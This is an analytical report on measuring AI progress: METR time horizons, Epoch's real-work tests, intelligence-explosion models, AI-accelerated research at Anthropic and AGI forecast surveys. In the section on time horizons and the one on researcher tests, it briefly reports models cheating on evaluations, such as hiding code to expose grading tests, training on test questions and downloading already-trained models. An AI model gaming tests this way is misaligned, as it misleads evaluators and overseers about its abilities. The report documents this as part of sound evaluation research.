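Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested whether the best models could do its staff's jobs. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks drawn from Epoch's work and had the results graded by hand. No model met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher.

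On research tasks, the models showed faults that exams rarely detect. They reused existing ideas, stayed with their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans. This may be the most serious fault, because a system that can't tell that its draft is worse has no basis for revising it.

A model could fail this test and still count as AGI, because AGI only has to match capable people and Epoch is one small employer with demanding standards. The study is stronger evidence against the idea that scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) predict usefulness. The two leading models roughly tie on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, but their scores on real work were 17 points apart.

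A model can outscore another on an overall benchmark index and still trail it in a particular area. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but scored 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a similar split between work that a computer can score and work that takes judgement. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added open-ended tasks relevant to AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In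 the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, works best where a program can check success at once. A good choice of research direction is much harder to reward, because it may take a year to find out whether the choice was good.

Reliability is a separate weakness. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google collected 544 questions that people find easy. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try. When the models had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 86%. The researchers argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the best a model can do and hide how poorly it can perform.

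A gap of ten points matters on a long job because errors accumulate. If a system gets each step right 97% of the time, and the errors are independent, it completes five steps without a mistake 86% of the time and a hundred steps only 5% of the time. It can still finish the job if it notices and corrects its mistakes, so the ability to check its own work helps more than a small gain in accuracy.

Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so it exaggerates how often models fail on easy questions in general. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less on visual questions than on text. This looks more like weak visual perception than a general lack of common sense, though weak visual perception would still rule out many jobs.

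### How METR measures a time horizon

A score of 65% or 86% has no natural unit, so it is hard to draw a trend through scores from different tests. METR's answer is the time horizon, which measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people succeed, one in an hour and the other in four, the task counts as a two-hour task.
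2. An AI agent, meaning a model with tools and a program that lets it act repeatedly, attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's probability of success from the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* also explains.
4. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is found the same way and is always shorter.

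The curve is logistic, and one can write it as

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* says how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites METR's risk report of May 2026, which put the best public models of that February and March at a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours. The uncertainty is large, from 5 to 61 hours for the first figure and from 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes for the second.

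If we take the two central figures at face value, *k* is 2/3. The curve then implies that such a model would succeed 90% of the time on tasks of about 27 minutes, and 99% of the time only on tasks under a minute long. METR published neither figure. It declines to report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, so the 99% figure is only a rough indication. Even so, it is a reason to doubt that a "12-hour" model can be left alone for a day and a half like a colleague.

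The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can do, though people often misread it as the time an AI can work by itself. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, so a model with a two-hour horizon does not have an even chance on every two-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

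The comparison with humans also somewhat favors the AI. The professionals start each task without background, like a new hire or a freelancer, and an employee who already knows the project would often be faster. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have clear instructions, and a program can score them. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests on it.

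### Extrapolating to a month of work

The appeal of the time horizon for planners is that it has grown at a fairly steady rate. If it doubles every *d* months, the time it takes to grow from *H*₀ to *H*₁ is

*d* × log₂(*H*₁/*H*₀).

A working month is about 167 hours. To get there from an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours, the horizon must grow by a factor of 111, which is 6.8 doublings. From a 50% horizon of 12 hours it takes 3.8. METR's original estimate, based on models from 2019 to early 2025, was a doubling about every seven months. More recent models have improved faster, with a doubling about every four months, and METR (2026), in its January revision of the test, put the pace since 2024 at 89 days. Counting from March 2026, the results are:

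| Starting point | Doublings | Seven months each | Four months each | 89 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours at 50% success | 3.8 | 27 months (mid-2028) | 15 months (mid-2027) | 11 months (early 2027) |
| 1.5 hours at 80% success | 6.8 | 48 months (early 2030) | 27 months (mid-2028) | 20 months (late 2027) |

The newsletter Understanding AI made a similar calculation from GPT-5's horizon of around three hours and also arrived at 2028 for month-long tasks. Replacing the March figures with a newer model's would change these dates only if that model were above or below the trend.

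The estimate of when AI systems will be able to do month-long tasks shifts by about three years depending on the choice of success rate and doubling time. It also depends on measurement error in the starting point. At four months per doubling, systems would reach month-long tasks in 20 months if their 50% horizon is now at the low end of METR's range, and in 6 months if it is at the high end.

The calculation assumes that the doubling time stays the same. METR reports that an exponential curve fits the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and that it has seen no sign of a slowdown. But the early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential. METR points out that when only that part is available, small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of where the curve will level off. So a good fit doesn't show that growth will continue.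 Whether it does depends on causes such as the supply of compute and how much AI speeds up its own development.

The extrapolation in the table also assumes that a month-long task differs from a day-long one only in length. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. A real month of work involves colleagues, changes of plan, and decisions whose results only become clear weeks later. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January test took eight hours or more, and METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, which reduces this measurement problem, but the extrapolation starts from the older test.

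A third assumption is that software is representative of other kinds of work. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon in some field were a hundred times shorter than in software, the gap would be 6.6 doublings, or about 27 months at the four-month pace and almost four years at the seven-month pace. AI's horizon could then pass a month of work in programming while still being shorter than an afternoon in a field that a ministry cares about more.

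Finally, some apparent successes come from cheating. In a June post that OpenAI had to approve, METR (2026) reported that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating. The model's detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model that METR had evaluated with that setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would later grade it. According to Metavert, METR's May report found that at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. Counting a cheat as a success overstates the horizon, but counting it as a failure may understate it, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly.

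### The claim that AGI already exists

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, the academics Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that current language models are already AGI. They take general intelligence to require competence across many domains, with enough depth in each, but not perfection or mastery of every domain, since no human has either. They also think it need not resemble or exceed human intelligence.

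Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest, the level of Turing's test, includes holding a conversation, passing school exams and simple reasoning. The second, expert level, includes gold-medal results in international competitions, doctoral-level problems in several fields and complex programming. The highest, superhuman level, requires revolutionary discoveries and consistent superiority to leading experts. They hold that models have reached the first two tiers and that the third is not required for general intelligence, because almost no human reaches it and we still call humans intelligent. They conclude that general intelligence best explains the models' performance, the same reasoning by which each of us judges other people to be intelligent.

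The Riemann proof has strengthened their case since then, because it is at least close to the third tier. But their comparison with humans is weak in one respect, because abilities that go together in humans often don't in AI systems. When a person passes a doctoral exam, we can safely assume they have many abilities the exam didn't test, such as remembering last week's meeting or noticing that a plan has gone wrong. Epoch found, for example, that models that do brilliantly on exams could not meet an ordinary research employer's standard.

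The philosopher Edward Feser rejects any inference from behaviour to thought. He argues that a machine designed to imitate the products of thought will produce them whether or not it thinks, much as a skilled conjuror's show is no evidence of magic. His position is close to Searle's and, like Searle's, matters little to planning.

A reply in *Nature*'s correspondence pages objected that approximating human answers statistically is different from general intelligence. Unlike Feser's objection, this one can be tested. A system that only approximates familiar answers should do badly on unfamiliar problems. The drop from 97% to 86% in *Humanity's First Exam* partly fits that prediction, since some of the failures were on close variants of easy questions. The Riemann proof counts against it, because there was no existing proof to approximate.

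Much of the dispute arises because the two sides compare AI with capable people on tasks of different sizes. Today's best models probably do at least as well as capable people on exam questions and short pieces of code, but not on a week-long job with vague instructions and a demanding reader. Planners who expect AGI to transform an economy or an army need AI that can do the longer jobs, so the arrival of AGI in Chen and colleagues' sense does not confirm the timing claim these planners rely on.

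### Whether benchmarks measure what they claim to

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A spelling test, for example, is a poor measure of intelligence even if its scores are accurate. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Many were meant to measure qualities, such as "reasoning" or "safety", that their designers had defined vaguely or that researchers define in conflicting ways. Only 16% used statistical tests to compare models, so readers often could not tell whether a small lead was due to chance.

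These problems affect some of the 2026 results much more than others. The Riemann proof is itself the achievement, so there is no need to infer a general ability from a sample of questions. Zero Energy is nearly as direct, at least for networks like it. The time horizon is well defined, but it is less valid when people use it to measure how much of an employee's job AI can do, which METR warns against.

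A verified success shows that a system can do a task under the test's conditions, but a failure may only mean that the testers gave it poor tools or too little time. Epoch's study tested six models with a particular setup, so it doesn't show what they might do with a better one. Successes therefore matter most to the claim that AGI is possible, but an employer, or a ministry that wants to rely on AI in a crisis, has to give failures at least as much weight.

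Researchers can build a long series of results only for tasks that are easy to score, and reinforcement learning also works best on those tasks. The measured trends are therefore probably biased toward the work at which AI improves fastest. METR found similar growth in other fields, which is some reassurance, but the tasks in those fields also had clear answers. METR's November tasks provide an early reading on research judgement, and it will take several more readings before anyone can say how fast models are improving at it.

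## Whether progress can continue: compute, money and AI's own research

Projecting time horizons forward assumes that whatever made AI improve will go on doing so. AI has improved because companies trained models with more compute, collected more and better data and found better algorithms, and because investors paid for all of it. Researchers often combine compute and algorithms into a single quantity:

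effective compute = training compute × compute multiplier.

The compute multiplier measures how efficiently algorithms use compute. If a new training method reaches the same performance with half the compute, the multiplier doubles. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of leading models was growing about fourfold a year. It also estimated that better algorithms halved the compute a language model needed for a given performance about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. On those figures, effective compute, which is raw compute times the multiplier, was growing about elevenfold a year. Raw compute accounted for a little more than half of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

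### How long chips, electricity and capital can keep growing

Factories and power stations take years to build, so raw compute is easier to forecast than algorithms. In August 2024 Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated that by 2030 a company could probably do a training run 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's. At the historical pace of fourfold growth a year, training runs would reach that size six to seven years after GPT-4, so the pace could last until about the end of the decade.

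Electricity was the tightest constraint. A single campus drawing 1 to 5 gigawatts would support a training run 500 to 15,000 times the size of GPT-4's, while chip production would allow one 5,000 to 250,000 times as large. The top of the electricity range is 30 times the bottom, a gap of about two and a half years at fourfold annual growth. Such a run would also cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and the estimate doesn't address whether anyone would pay for it, only what suppliers could deliver.

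Willingness to pay depends largely on revenue. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. Part of the acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total, since its revenue has grown tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. Growth like this can't last long, because revenue of $100 billion that multiplied by eight every year would exceed the present output of the world economy in under four years. By then either revenue growth will have slowed or AI will have become transformative.

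Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* lists the pace of chip fabrication and grid expansion, and the bandwidth between chips, as possible limits on progress. It also allows for a sudden loss of chips or power. A war over Taiwan, where one company makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, would cause such a loss. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because no capability it measures has levelled off yet. That observation is fair, but it is little help in predicting a shortage that hasn't started.

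### The intelligence explosion as a model

If the supply of compute grows more slowly, better algorithms will have to make up the difference, and AI may increasingly find them itself. Chalmers extended his argument for human-level AI to systems that design their successors. If people build a human-level AI by a method they can improve, he argued, improving it will give them a system better than any human at most things, including designing AI, and that system can design a better one. This process leads to superintelligence only if each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012), a reply to Chalmers, distinguishes an explosion of intelligence from an explosion of speed, since running a mind faster doesn't make it more intelligent.

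Economists' models of innovation make the word "proportionate" precise. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI, so that a fixed stock of chips supplies research labour in proportion to *A*. In the form that Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out, and with compute held constant,

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*).

The exponent *λ* describes how research output grows with research labour. It is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way or duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* describes how much harder each advance is than the last. Each doubling of *A* then takes 2^(*β*−*λ*) times as long as the one before. The outcome therefore turns on the ratio *r* = *λ*/*β*: doublings get shorter if *r* is above 1 and longer if it is below 1. With *β* set to 1 and a first doubling of 12 months, the results are:

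| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the one before | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 78 months | 30 years |
| 1 | 1 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |

At *r* = 1.2 the doubling times form a shrinking geometric series, so in theory any number of doublings would fit into about 93 months. The quantity would then grow without limit in a finite time, reaching what mathematicians call a singularity.

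The example somewhat favours an explosion. With *β* at 1, a ratio of 1.2 requires *λ* to be 1.2, which means that doubling the labour more than doubles the work done. Ord's version doesn't allow this. The ratio determines whether progress accelerates, but not how fast. If *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.5, the ratio is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the one before, and the series lasts about 15 years.

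Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill argue in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could speed up its own development through three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, improves chip technology, and helps produce more chips. They think each loop alone could make progress accelerate, and that effective compute could grow by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. Software would probably go first, because improving it doesn't require building new factories. But if software gains ran out early, the slower loops could still lead to an intelligence explosion.

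The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that sustained acceleration is an extraordinary claim, and that its defenders have offered far less evidence than it needs. He also argues that good ideas get harder to find. The chip industry, for example, needs about 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s to keep doubling chip density on schedule. Research also runs into bottlenecks and physical limits, and in fields such as chess, exponential growth in computing power has produced only roughly linear gains in performance.

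The chip figures are a weaker objection than they look. Between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s, chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times. If we credit all the progress to that effort, *r* is about 5, far above the threshold of 1. That estimate overstates the case for an explosion, because capital and better computers also helped. Still, the figures show that ideas can get much harder to find without *r* falling below 1.

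Ord partly answers the point about linear gains. Chess ratings are the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, so the same progress is linear on one scale and exponential on the other. The model depends on how much research a system gets done, which neither scale measures.

The objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer, because researchers have to test their ideas and experiments use compute. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, and compute stays fixed, doubling the labour multiplies output by only 1.41. That halves *λ*, so an *r* of 1.2 would fall to 0.6 and the explosion would not last.

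Ord accepts the feedback loop but objects to the smooth equation, because an AI system doesn't improve continuously. Someone, or some system, has to design and train a successor before the successor's ability can contribute to the next round. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many fit into a finite period. Each adds a finite amount, so a singularity is impossible however large the gains per round. A singularity requires generation times that shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many of them to add up to a finite total.

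Progress could still be extremely fast. Suppose each round doubles AI's ability and no round can take less than three months. In the *r* = 1.2 example, the acceleration would stop at the eleventh doubling, and ability would then grow 16-fold a year. Ord thinks it plausible that growth would speed up as AI takes over the research, settle into a fast exponential, and finally level off at a ceiling. Hardware, algorithms or training data could set that ceiling well below the theoretical limits of intelligence.

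### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

The best evidence comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens for the project.

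METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR says this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

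METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and that other causes mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

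Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that the redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up. They also cover the analysis of bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Those are the two findings that matter most for an intelligence explosion. METR also cautions that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, so releasing it would not necessarily settle the question.

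Anthropic has reasons to report both faster and slower progress. It is preparing to sell shares, and rapid progress impresses investors. But its safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as before AI contributed much, which gives it a reason to report a lower number. In a public document in August, it said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects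 from future models.

Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, shows why doubling overall progress implies a much larger increase in research labour. If algorithms supply a share *s* of the growth in effective compute, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress must become 1 + 1/*s* times as fast for the total to double. That factor is 3 if *s* is one half and 2.5 if it is two thirds. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, labour must rise by the square of that factor. Cotra estimates that doubling progress takes four to nine times as much labour, and perhaps ten times once she allows for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about twelve.

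Other estimates of the labour needed vary widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that doubling progress requires about a fivefold acceleration of labour, and attributes a figure of about eight to the AI Futures Project's model. Anthropic's earlier estimate implied about forty. Staff reports are a poor way to choose between these estimates. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) judged that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them.

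Anthropic also measures how much of its research AI leads. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Claude led about 26% of the work under human supervision in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and that no work was fully autonomous. To produce these figures, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and had Claude investigate how staff did each kind of work. A separate Claude model then rated the work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

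The product under test produced these ratings, and Epoch's study of real work found that models tend to favor their own output. The share also doesn't measure speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the speed would require large gains in the work that people and AI do together. That is possible, because more than 90% of the work is at least collaborative.

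### Tests of AI as a researcher

Outside tests avoid Anthropic's conflict of interest, though they cover much smaller pieces of research. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), from a team based mostly at research institutes in Tübingen, gave AI agents a raw language model, one advanced chip and ten hours to improve the model's score on a chosen benchmark by training it. Across 28 combinations of model and benchmark, the best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the raw models and 51.1% for the versions their developers had trained further.

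The developers used far more compute, but they also had to produce a generally useful model, whereas each agent could aim at a single test. Agents sometimes beat the developers on narrow targets. One reached 89% at calling software functions, compared with 67% for Google's version of the same model. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by downloading a model that someone else had already trained. The scores date from March, and *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several later systems that did better by giving the agents a more structured way of working.

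*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments, a skill that people at Anthropic still regard as a human strength. A model designed experiments for eight open-ended research tasks, and a fixed coding agent carried them out so that programming skill would not affect the result. The human baseline for each task was the best attempt among 24 recruited experts. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the baseline score with 2.3 times less experimental compute (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

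This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. If compute for experiments is the bottleneck, this kind of gain would ease it. The models have become much quicker at reaching an expert's result, but their final scores show no similar break in the trend and still double only every 14.6 months.

AI is still worse than people at choosing what to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with about 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared proposals that models wrote from the literature of 2025 with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but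 fell far behind on concrete approaches. The test penalises good ideas that nobody published, so it may understate the models' ability.

Anthropic replies that most progress in AI is incremental, and that a system without good research taste could still speed it up greatly if people supplied the direction. That seems right for one doubling of the pace, but a long series of doublings would require people to set directions ever faster, or AI to learn to set them.

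### What faster progress does to a lead

The measurements strengthen the timing claim. If progress stays at twice its old pace, work that would have taken five years will take two and a half. Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation in which the acceleration compounds gives superintelligence within a year. But the evidence comes mainly from tasks with clear answers and from a single company, and one change of pace is too little to estimate *r*. Ord shows that we can't tell from returns over a finite period whether a process will explode. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that an explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, and that the public depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

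The model above also shows how an explosion could turn a small lead into a decisive one, a danger that Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Suppose a follower repeats the leader's path exactly six months later. With *β* at 1 and the leader's next doubling due in 12 months, the leader's ability exceeds the follower's by these factors:

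| Months from now | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 84 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 14 |
| 90 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 350 |

Even in the explosive case, the lead looks unremarkable for most of the seven and a half years, and nearly all of its growth comes at the end. A minimum generation time prevents this late growth. If doublings can't take less than three months, a six-month lead levels off at a factor of 4. Once the leader nears a ceiling, the follower catches up, unless the leader has used its time ahead to stop the follower.

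A real follower could also take a shorter path than the leader did. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived, and published methods or released models can help rivals without any spying. But a leader that keeps its best systems for its own research could pull away from rivals who have only the public versions. Davidson and colleagues expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one company or country by default, but they expect an explosion that depends on chips and factories to spread power across many. METR's figures do not show which of these is under way, because they measure how fast Anthropic is moving, not how far behind its rivals will be.

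## Surveys and forecasts of when AGI will arrive

METR's figures cover one company and mostly tasks with clear answers, so estimating when AGI will arrive still depends on judgement. The most useful recent collection of forecasts is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute's standing panel began in 2025 with over 300 experts from computer science, economics, policy and the AI industry. It also includes about 1,400 members of the American public and 60 superforecasters, people who did unusually well in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The panel answered this round of questions between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

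Under the institute's demanding definition, AGI must be a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. Running it may cost at most five times as much as the human labour. AI that only matched capable people at most cognitive tasks would not qualify. Neither would a system that a company or an army kept to itself, although a rival might fear that kind of system most.

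The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance and, if it happens, expects it in 2047.

### Reading the 80% and the 2050 together

Quoting 2050 without the 80% makes AGI look closer than the median expert thinks it is. To get the overall chance by a given year, one multiplies the two figures:

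| Year | Chance by then if AGI arrives this century | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. If the conditional chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, that happens in about 2057.

This calculation is rough, because the medians come from separate questions. Suppose three panellists put the chance of AGI this century at 95%, 80% and 30%, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes at all, at 90%, 20% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. It would be better to multiply each panellist's answers before taking the median. In this example, that gives individual chances of AGI by 2050 of 86%, 16% and 15%, with a median of 16%.

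Even so, a forecast of 80% means the median expert sees a one in five chance that the panel will not recognise AGI in the next 74 years. That 20% covers technical failure, a major war, an effective ban, and a system that meets the standard but costs too much to run, among other outcomes. Even a higher figure would not establish the strong form of the inevitability claim, because panellists were predicting what will happen under the policies they expect, not under every possible policy.

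For a ministry that plans ten years ahead, the table implies a chance somewhat below 20%, so the median expert thinks the timing claim is probably false on this definition. But defence ministries prepare for many less likely events, and a chance of one in six or seven is too high to ignore if the consequences would be decisive.

AI could also transform the economy before it meets the institute's definition of AGI. The panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale that runs up to 10. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that AI will rank with agriculture (level 9) and an 11% chance that it will rank with the rise of humans (level 10). The combined 35% is higher than the forecast of about 20% for AGI by 2039, but the gap is only suggestive because the first figure is an average and the second comes from medians. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who had also answered the question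 nine months earlier, the mean rating rose by 0.20 of a level for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters. Because these were the same people, a change in the panel's membership cannot explain the rise.

### Earlier surveys

Researchers have been asking experts when AGI will arrive for half a century. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes a 1972 poll of a lecture audience in London, most of whom thought that something like human-level machine intelligence would take 50 years or more. They were right, but several bolder forecasters since then have been wrong.

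*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 whose median estimates were a 50% chance of AGI by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) objected that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts, while 72 had attended a conference on AGI. People who choose to work on AGI probably expect it sooner than their colleagues do, and the conference attendees did give earlier dates.

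A later series avoided that problem by contacting everyone who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. It began in 2016 with 352 researchers, whose answers appeared in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In the largest round, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) received answers from 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) still treated this round as the most recent large survey of experts when they reviewed the field for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

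| Survey | Milestone | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | High-level machine intelligence | 2040–2050 |
| 2016 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| 2022 | The same | 2060 |
| 2023 | The same | 2047 |
| 2023 | Machines can do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |

The last two rows are from the same survey. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, yet the second date is 69 years later. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why. Before answering the second question, respondents had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that machines would be among the last to take over. Perhaps thinking about specific occupations makes full automation seem harder than thinking about "every task" does.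 Some respondents may also have been thinking of when employers would adopt the machines, although the instructions for both questions were to consider only what was feasible.

The form of the question also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents named the year by which they thought the milestone had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of arriving, and the other half gave the chance that it would arrive within a fixed number of years. For the question about tasks, the forecasts reached a 50% chance after 17 years in the first group and 34 in the second. The headline date of 2047 combines the two groups with equal weight.

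The 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023 is probably real, since even the later of those two estimates was earlier than the combined one from 2022. But it came in the year after ChatGPT appeared, and the date had moved by only one year in the six years before that. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that in a smaller survey in 2019, people who had also answered in 2016 moved their combined date from 2062 to 2076, though that change was not statistically significant.

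Sceptics often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, which accompanied a report on the future of AI research (AAAI (2025)). According to TechSpot, 76% of the survey's 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists the report panel's reasons for doubt: trouble with long-term planning, no ability to keep learning, and no structured memory of past events.

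That result is about a method rather than a date. A respondent could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI by 2030 from a new idea. AI companies look for new ideas too, and better algorithms have supplied nearly half of the growth in effective compute. Each respondent had to decide how far a "current approach" could change before it became a new one. The survey also predates the results of 2026, and *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that two thirds of the respondents were academics. The survey is good evidence that many researchers thought something was missing in early 2025, but weak evidence about how long that will take to develop.

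### Timeline models

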